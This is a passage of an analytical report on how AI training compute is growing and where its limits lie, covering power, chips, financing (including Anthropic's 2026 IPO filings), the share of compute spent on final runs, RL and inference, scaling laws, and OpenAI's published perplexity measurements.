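| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027 to 2030 |
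| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2030 to 2033 |

Every range spans a factor of at least 30, or about two years of growth at the current rate. The limits are also based on supply in 2030. If the trend reached one of them in 2028, companies would not yet have built some of the necessary power lines and factories, and growth would slow to the pace of construction. No 2026 model is known to have passed Grok 4, so the actual dates could be later.

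Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that training compute would grow fourfold each year. Starting from Grok 4, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029 at that rate, or in spring 2029 if it grew fivefold each year. Physical limits seem to allow two or three more years of fast growth, but they make another decade of it very unlikely.

### Whether companies can keep paying

A typical 1 GW data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $230 billion, although a company could reuse the hardware for other work.

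The industry as a whole already spends more than that each year. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the year's expected capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, at nearly $700 billion. Axios noted that part of this money pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance, so the figure overstates purchases of computing power. A month later, Epoch AI described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

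Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for this growth with the cash from their businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

The prospectus Anthropic published for its planned share offering in October 2026 shows how quickly a frontier developer's compute spending can grow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. These amounts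 include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

Revenue has grown faster still. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times that of a year earlier. As a share of revenue, compute costs fell from 201% to 55%. If the trend continued, customers could pay for compute growth without much help from investors.

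That growth has begun to slow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.4 times a year, only slightly faster than the company's compute spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* describes the natural expectation that revenue growth will fall from 3 times a year to 2 times, then to 50% and lower, as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms.

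Slower revenue growth would slow the growth of training compute but not stop it. If performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year and training budgets doubled each year, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3 a year. If budgets rose by 50% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 2.2. With flat budgets, it would grow by a factor of 1.49, close to the pace before deep learning.

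Borrowing can let companies spend more than their revenue for a time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's programme of data centres and chips, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Anthropic did not borrow most of this money. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying.

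Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the lenders of the unsupported debt are also repaid last. Their willingness to lend suggests some confidence in Anthropic. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment, and Google covers part of the risk.

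Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That conclusion is convincing for the next year or two, but the case study covers one unusually fast-growing company, and most of the debt depends on guarantees from its suppliers. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as they had to pay out on the guarantees, and they might then be unwilling to support new loans. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same financing structure for more than 20 GW of capacity by the end of 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt.

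Anthropic has also signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a *New York Times* tally that The Indian Express cites. Some are conditional, so the company may spend less. Spread evenly, the full amount would be about $80 billion a year, only twice Anthropic's annualized spending in late 2026. At its current growth rate, its spending would pass that level within six months, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than these agreements provide.

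### Two earlier forecasts of a slowdown

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues examined how much compute had gone into progress on tasks such as image recognition and translation. They concluded that further progress along the same lines would soon become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the compute of the largest known run has risen about 1,600-fold. Thompson and colleagues were right that each further improvement takes a large increase in compute, as later scaling laws confirm, but wrong that the cost would soon be more than anyone was willing to pay. General-purpose language models could do many paid tasks, so a developer could recover the cost of one expensive run from millions of customers. Revenue from a model that only labelled photographs could not have supported the same budget.

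Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported, because of the cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of using so many chips at once. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms.

They were right that OpenAI's trend could not last. Growth of 11.5 times a year would require spending to rise almost eightfold a year, even with today's improvements in performance per dollar. If spending had risen that fast from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, a single run would have cost about $70 billion by late 2026, far more than Anthropic was spending on all its compute. But the end of that trend did not rule out very fast growth at a lower rate. Growth of 5 times a year required spending to rise about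 3.4-fold a year, which companies managed.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers may also choose not to train a model they could afford. OpenAI, for example, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model on hold until 28 August 2026. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The 2024 study of limits on scaling did not cover this kind of restraint. A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, lists tight regulation, a change in investors' mood, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

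A single pause has a modest effect on the record of compute growth. When compute grows 5 times a year, a one-month delay leaves the largest run about 13% below the trend, and a three-month delay leaves it about a third below. Both gaps are smaller than the usual error in estimating a model's compute. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves to the right but keeps its slope. Only repeated pauses that get longer with each generation, or a lasting cap on the size of runs, would reduce the growth rate.

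Developers may catch up after a pause, because data-centre construction continues in the meantime and a later run can use more and better chips. They also have a financial reason to resume: Anthropic has to make its lease payments whether or not it is training a model, although it can use idle training chips to serve customers.

Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research. A lasting, deliberate slowdown would therefore probably need an agreement among several developers or a rule that applies to all of them.

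## Where the compute goes now

The final training run behind a released model uses only a small part of its developer's compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments, generating training data and answering users' requests. A company that delays a large run, as OpenAI did in August 2026, therefore still has plenty of other work for its chips. Sevilla and colleagues measured the three eras by the compute used in final runs, so their method now leaves out most of the compute a leading company uses.

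### From experiments to the final run

Before the final run, developers run many smaller experiments and generate training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. They also train some models they never release. The final run consists of pre-training, followed by reinforcement learning (RL) and other post-training.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. The totals come from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning the accounts spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute in 2024. It combined training and research because it didn't know how OpenAI separates them.

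To find the share that went on final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Epoch AI knew more about the chips used to train it than about its parameters or data, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, with a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about $390 million.

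| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the two-year assumption is a guess. But if OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years, final runs would make up 7% of research and development (R&D) spending instead of about 10%. If the $1 billion was the full cost for 2024, they would make up 12%. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, they would make up only about a quarter.

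The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
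| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because such companies can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

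These figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations, because engineers work hard to keep chips busy during a final run, while chips sit idle between experiments and when jobs fail. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much larger that share is.

Research now uses a lot of inference, because researchers have AI agents write code and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That was 62% more than in September. The same money would rent 50 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. The agents probably use less compute than that, because customer prices normally include a profit margin. This compute counts as inference, even though its purpose is to build the next model.

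### How reinforcement learning uses compute

An estimate of the arithmetic in RL needs one term for writing the model's attempts at each task and another for learning from them:

RL compute ≈ 2 × *N* × tokens generated + 6 × *N* × tokens trained on,

where *N* is the number of active parameters. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it discards three attempts out of four, generation accounts for 57%.

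Generation takes a much larger share of the chips' time. In pre-training the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before it can start the next. For every new token, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again, along with the key-value cache, which holds stored results for the earlier tokens. They then do only a little arithmetic with each number they fetch.

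Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them from memory once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. In the example, 100 users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000. By Epoch AI's formulas, the arithmetic for all the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds. Writing the answers takes about 920 milliseconds of memory traffic but at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic, so without other work the chips' arithmetic units would be idle about 95% of that time.

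Operators can reduce the waste by using larger batches, since one reading of the parameters serves every user in a batch. They can also use the idle units to process other users' prompts, and have a small draft model propose several tokens for the large model to check at once.

Denain and Wu allowed for this inefficiency by assuming utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. If training achieves 30% and generation 5%, and the developer trains once on each generated token, generation takes twice as much chip time as training, despite needing only a third as many operations. A FLOP count would therefore greatly understate the cost of this RL run.

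Outsiders also rarely know how many attempts a developer generated. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were trained with RL to work through a problem before answering, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that a standard set of speed tests for training systems now includes a separate test of RL on a model with 397 billion parameters.

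### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the previous one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had followed that pattern, twice the estimate for all of Grok 4's training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

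Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found RL techniques that made extra post-training far more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training produce a model as good as one made with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

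The new methods let OpenAI build a better model with less compute, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time to apply them to GPT-4.5 itself. RL takes a lot of trial and error, each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good training tasks take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

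The argument is plausible but indirect, since OpenAI published neither model's training compute. A small model can take a lot of compute if the developer uses enough data or enough RL, so Epoch AI's conclusion depends on its judgement that OpenAI couldn't yet run RL productively at the scale of GPT-4.5. The conclusion also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably greater than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

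GPT-5 was part of a wider change in which the most capable models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest known run grew 24-fold.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, if RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it catches up after eight months. After that, scaling RL further requires a much larger total training budget, so RL can't keep growing faster than total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said a shortage of good data or RL tasks could prevent this.

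OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but public information doesn't show whether the prediction was right. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was still the largest known run. At 40% utilisation, Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and training time imply that GPT-4.5 used between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-6 could have used more than GPT-4.5 without exceeding Grok 4.

### Training small models for longer

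When only the cost of training matters, there is an optimal way to divide compute between a model's size and its data. Chinchilla became the standard example, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 per parameter. Developers train on so much more data than is optimal because they also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run.

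Let *T* be the number of tokens the model will process after pre-training. Each takes about two operations per parameter, so the total over the model's life is

total compute ≈ 6*ND* + 2*NT*.

A smaller model reduces both terms, but it needs more data to reach the same prediction error. To find the best compromise, suppose the error has one part that shrinks with model size as *N*^(−*α*) and another that shrinks with data as *D*^(−*α*). Minimising total compute for a fixed error then gives

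best tokens per parameter = training-only optimum × (1 + *T*/3*D*)^(1/*α*).

The Chinchilla experiments suggested exponents near 0.3. If a model will process three times as many tokens in use as it was pre-trained on, the bracket equals 2 and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is about ten times the training-only optimum. A model with this ratio has 38% as many parameters as one at the training-only optimum and trains on 3.9 times as much data. Training it takes 48% more compute, but running it takes 62% less per token, so total compute is about 39% lower.

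RL strengthens the case for a small model, because the attempts generated during RL also count towards *T*. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX and used to design TPUs at Google, estimated in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast that RL may lead developers to over-train models 100-fold relative to the Chinchilla optimum. If he meant tokens per parameter, then by the formula above, *T* would have to be about nine times *D*.

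Heavily used models could easily reach that. Nine times Qwen3-8B's training data is 324 trillion tokens. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, which adds up to 324 trillion in about three days, though it spreads them over many models. The formula also understates the advantage of smaller models, because it assumes every operation takes the same chip time, when generated tokens take more per operation.

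The limited supply of good text pushes the other way, because a developer that runs out of new text has to reuse old text or generate more, and a model learns less from repeated text. The formula also assumes that the scaling relationship holds far outside the range of the original experiments. Pope's factor of 100 is therefore best read as a rough estimate of where the incentives lead, and the ratio will vary widely between models.

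Over-training makes training compute harder to interpret. Two models with the same training FLOP may differ in capability because one developer sought the lowest error from the run, while the other accepted a higher error to get a model that is cheaper to use.

### Capacity for serving agents

In 2024, about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending went to inference. By 2025, its compute was split roughly evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Agents add to the demand for inference because they work through long tasks in many steps, and each step refers to a long history of instructions, files and earlier results.

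A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how well it handles this work. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory with cached results, so operators have to move some of those results to slower storage. Operators also try to send each new request to a machine that already holds the relevant history.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold.

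iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian summary of the finding, gives more detail. The comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the 90% range for the growth in inference capacity is 4.2 to 5.1. Each request in the model has 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, Nvidia's GB300 does as much as eight of the older H200s. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents.

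The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Nvidia's next platform should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip over the GB300, compared with eight times for the previous step.

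Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study of the compute crunch that inference capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because much of the growth may come from small, cheap models. If demand grows faster than capacity, companies will have to choose between serving customers and training. The size of a training run would then depend partly on how much revenue its developer was willing to give up.

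The same hardware gains should also make RL cheaper, since so much of its chip time goes to generating text. A record in FLOP would not show that improvement, because the number of operations stays the same.

### A fourth era or a new unit

Sevilla and colleagues identified eras by changes in the growth of training compute. By that standard, a fourth era would require a lasting change in the growth of final runs, and the evidence for such a change is weak. The largest known runs followed the old trend until Grok 4 in July 2025. If they had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but no published estimate comes close. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports having limited data on closed frontier models after early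 2025. Growth in the record also paused between 2016 and 2019, then recovered.

A better argument for a fourth era is that the best models, most clearly GPT-5, are no longer the ones with the largest training runs. But Epoch AI attributes this to a one-time discovery that reinforcement learning (RL), a neglected part of training, gave unusually good returns. Once RL takes up a large share of the budget, the best models should again be the ones trained with the most compute.

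OpenAI's total computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It grew about 4.1 times a year, doubling every 5.9 months, which is almost the same rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for most models of the deep-learning era. At 40% utilisation, the December 2025 fleet could perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for 43 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

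This unit includes the experiments, data generation and RL that aren't part of final runs, and it doesn't depend on how a developer divides work between models. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, for example, nobody has to decide which model's total should include that compute.

It has weaknesses as a historical series. It measures a company's computing capacity rather than how much of it the company used. OpenAI's figures are three year-end values that Epoch AI converted from electrical power, and they leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. They are also based on peak FLOP/s, the measure that fell far behind inference capacity in 2026. No comparable figures exist for the laboratories of the 1990s.

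Total compute also includes both the compute used to build better models and the compute used to serve more customers. R&D compute per company would measure only the first, and it may be growing more slowly. OpenAI's projected R&D spending for 2025 was 1.8 times that of 2024. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much performance, the average rate in recent years, its R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold, much less than its total capacity did. This calculation covers one company and uses two uncertain figures, so it can't establish a trend.

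The evidence supports a new measure, R&D compute, more than it supports a fourth era. Only the compute used in final training runs can be compared with AlexNet or the Perceptron, but forecasts of how much compute companies will put into improving their models should use R&D compute wherever companies disclose it.

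## What compute growth can forecast about capability

Forecasts of AI capability based on compute depend on two relationships, one between compute and prediction error and one between prediction error and useful abilities. Researchers have measured the relationship between compute and error precisely enough to use it in calculations. Abilities are harder to predict from error, and some of the largest recent gains in ability did not come from lower prediction error.

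### From compute to prediction error

Developers usually express prediction error as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives an error of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a test text.

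The best-known formula for this error comes from the experiments behind DeepMind's Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*L* is the log-perplexity of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from using a finite model and finite data.

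Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts and repeated the fit.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

With the original constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a model term of 0.084, a data term of 0.163 and a total error of 1.94. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute to train a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the data. The model term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.9. Their sum falls from 0.25 to 0.12, so a hundredfold increase in compute halves the error that training can remove but lowers the total only from 1.94 to 1.81.

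Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original constants fitted the recovered data poorly. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since intervals that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500. With the corrected constants, the same hundredfold increase divides the two terms by 2.2 and 2.3.

The correction also removes an inconsistency. A developer gets the lowest error for a given amount of compute when *α* times the model term equals *β* times the data term. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's showcase model, the original constants give 0.028 for the model product and 0.046 for the data product, which would mean DeepMind trained it on too little data. Under the corrected constants both are about 0.028, so the balance between model size and data is almost exactly what DeepMind intended.

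Under the corrected formula, the removable error is proportional to compute^(−0.18) when developers keep to the best split. If compute grows fivefold each year, that error falls by about a quarter annually, and after five years it is about a quarter of what it was. This is the most dependable forecast from compute growth, but it depends on developers finding enough new data of the same quality and on the formula holding far beyond the models used to fit it.

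### From prediction error to abilities

Log-perplexity averages a model's prediction error over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. On a page that includes an addition problem, the digits of the answer are a handful of tokens among hundreds, so a model could learn to add without much change in its average error.

A gradual rise in a model's success rate on each step can produce a much sharper rise in its success rate on a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61% of the time.

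*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Both families improved steadily at predicting text well below those amounts of compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides gradual improvement. Some sudden gains became smooth when they gave partial credit. Their argument explains the shape of the curves but helps little with forecasting. Someone who needs a sum to be exactly right can't use a nearly correct answer, and the smoother score doesn't show in advance how much error a given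 job can tolerate.

Forecasts work better when results from other models already cover part of the range. To forecast Llama 3.1 405B's science score, for example, Meta used compute to predict the model's error on the correct answers, then used that error to predict the score. It could relate error to score because it had already measured both for other models. Forecasters can't do this for an ability that no model has yet shown.

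Abilities can also improve while prediction error stays the same. RL makes a model far better at mathematics and programming without improving the base model, the version that pre-training produces. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to frontier training compute since 2020, so faster growth in the size of training runs does not obviously explain the faster rise in scores.

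Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates its size at 90%. It also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well straight and bending curves predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three depend on tasks that a computer can score, where RL works best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate kinds of measurement would be.

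*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much capability improves without a reduction in prediction error. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted their ECI scores to release date and the log-perplexity of the base model, a measure of its prediction error. Among models whose base models had equal log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in prediction error.

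The result may not carry over to closed models, as Ivanov says, and 19 models over 18 months is a small sample. But it implies that a forecast based on pre-training alone would have missed roughly half of the gains in recent reasoning models.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms also lower prediction error. Effective compute accounts for both kinds of progress by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If algorithms are three times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

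In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, allowing each parameter and token to become more effective over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

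Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of prediction error and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year. The table combines each estimate with fivefold annual growth in physical compute.

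| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 15× | 3,400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | 30× (5× to 250×) | 27,000× (125× to 16 million×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 80× to 300× | 510,000× to 27 million× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pre-training, over a period that ended before reasoning models appeared. Benchmark scores also reflect RL and other post-training, so studies based on them include improvements that prediction error doesn't capture. These studies also overstate progress somewhat, since newer developers may train specifically for a benchmark or let its questions get into their training data.

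MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an older model falls. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which saves a great deal of compute but doesn't help anyone building the largest model. Multiplying 60 by 5 therefore overstates progress at the frontier, perhaps by a lot.

The range in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues is very wide, and at its low end algorithms contributed nothing. The width also has a statistical cause. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to an improvement.

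Multiplying the two factors assumes that they are independent, and there is evidence that they aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and combined their results with other published estimates. Together, the gains from 2012 to 2023 came to less than a factor of 100, while the method of the 2024 study implies a factor of tens of thousands. Much of the difference came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Developers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If physical compute grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

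A figure of 15 times a year is reasonable for the recent past, but it is risky to change the factor of 5 while holding the factor of 3 fixed.

### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the kind of data that outsiders had lacked. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of training.

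Log-perplexity converts into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token, which makes the numbers easier to picture. (The average here is a geometric mean.)

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

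Small drops in loss add up over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the probability that the model gives to a particular 100-token passage by a factor of about 3 million.

Pachocki associates each level with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began producing important results. He writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what the 0.68 to 0.70 range will bring. The measurements support the claim that lower error brings new abilities, but they don't make those abilities predictable.

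People read the chart in several ways over two days of public discussion, and METR soon published a formal analysis. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, with Tom Cunningham) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out one unreleased internal model also on the chart. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

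### Why the error began to fall faster

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI systems made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. If he is right, the acceleration is largely a delayed result of earlier spending.

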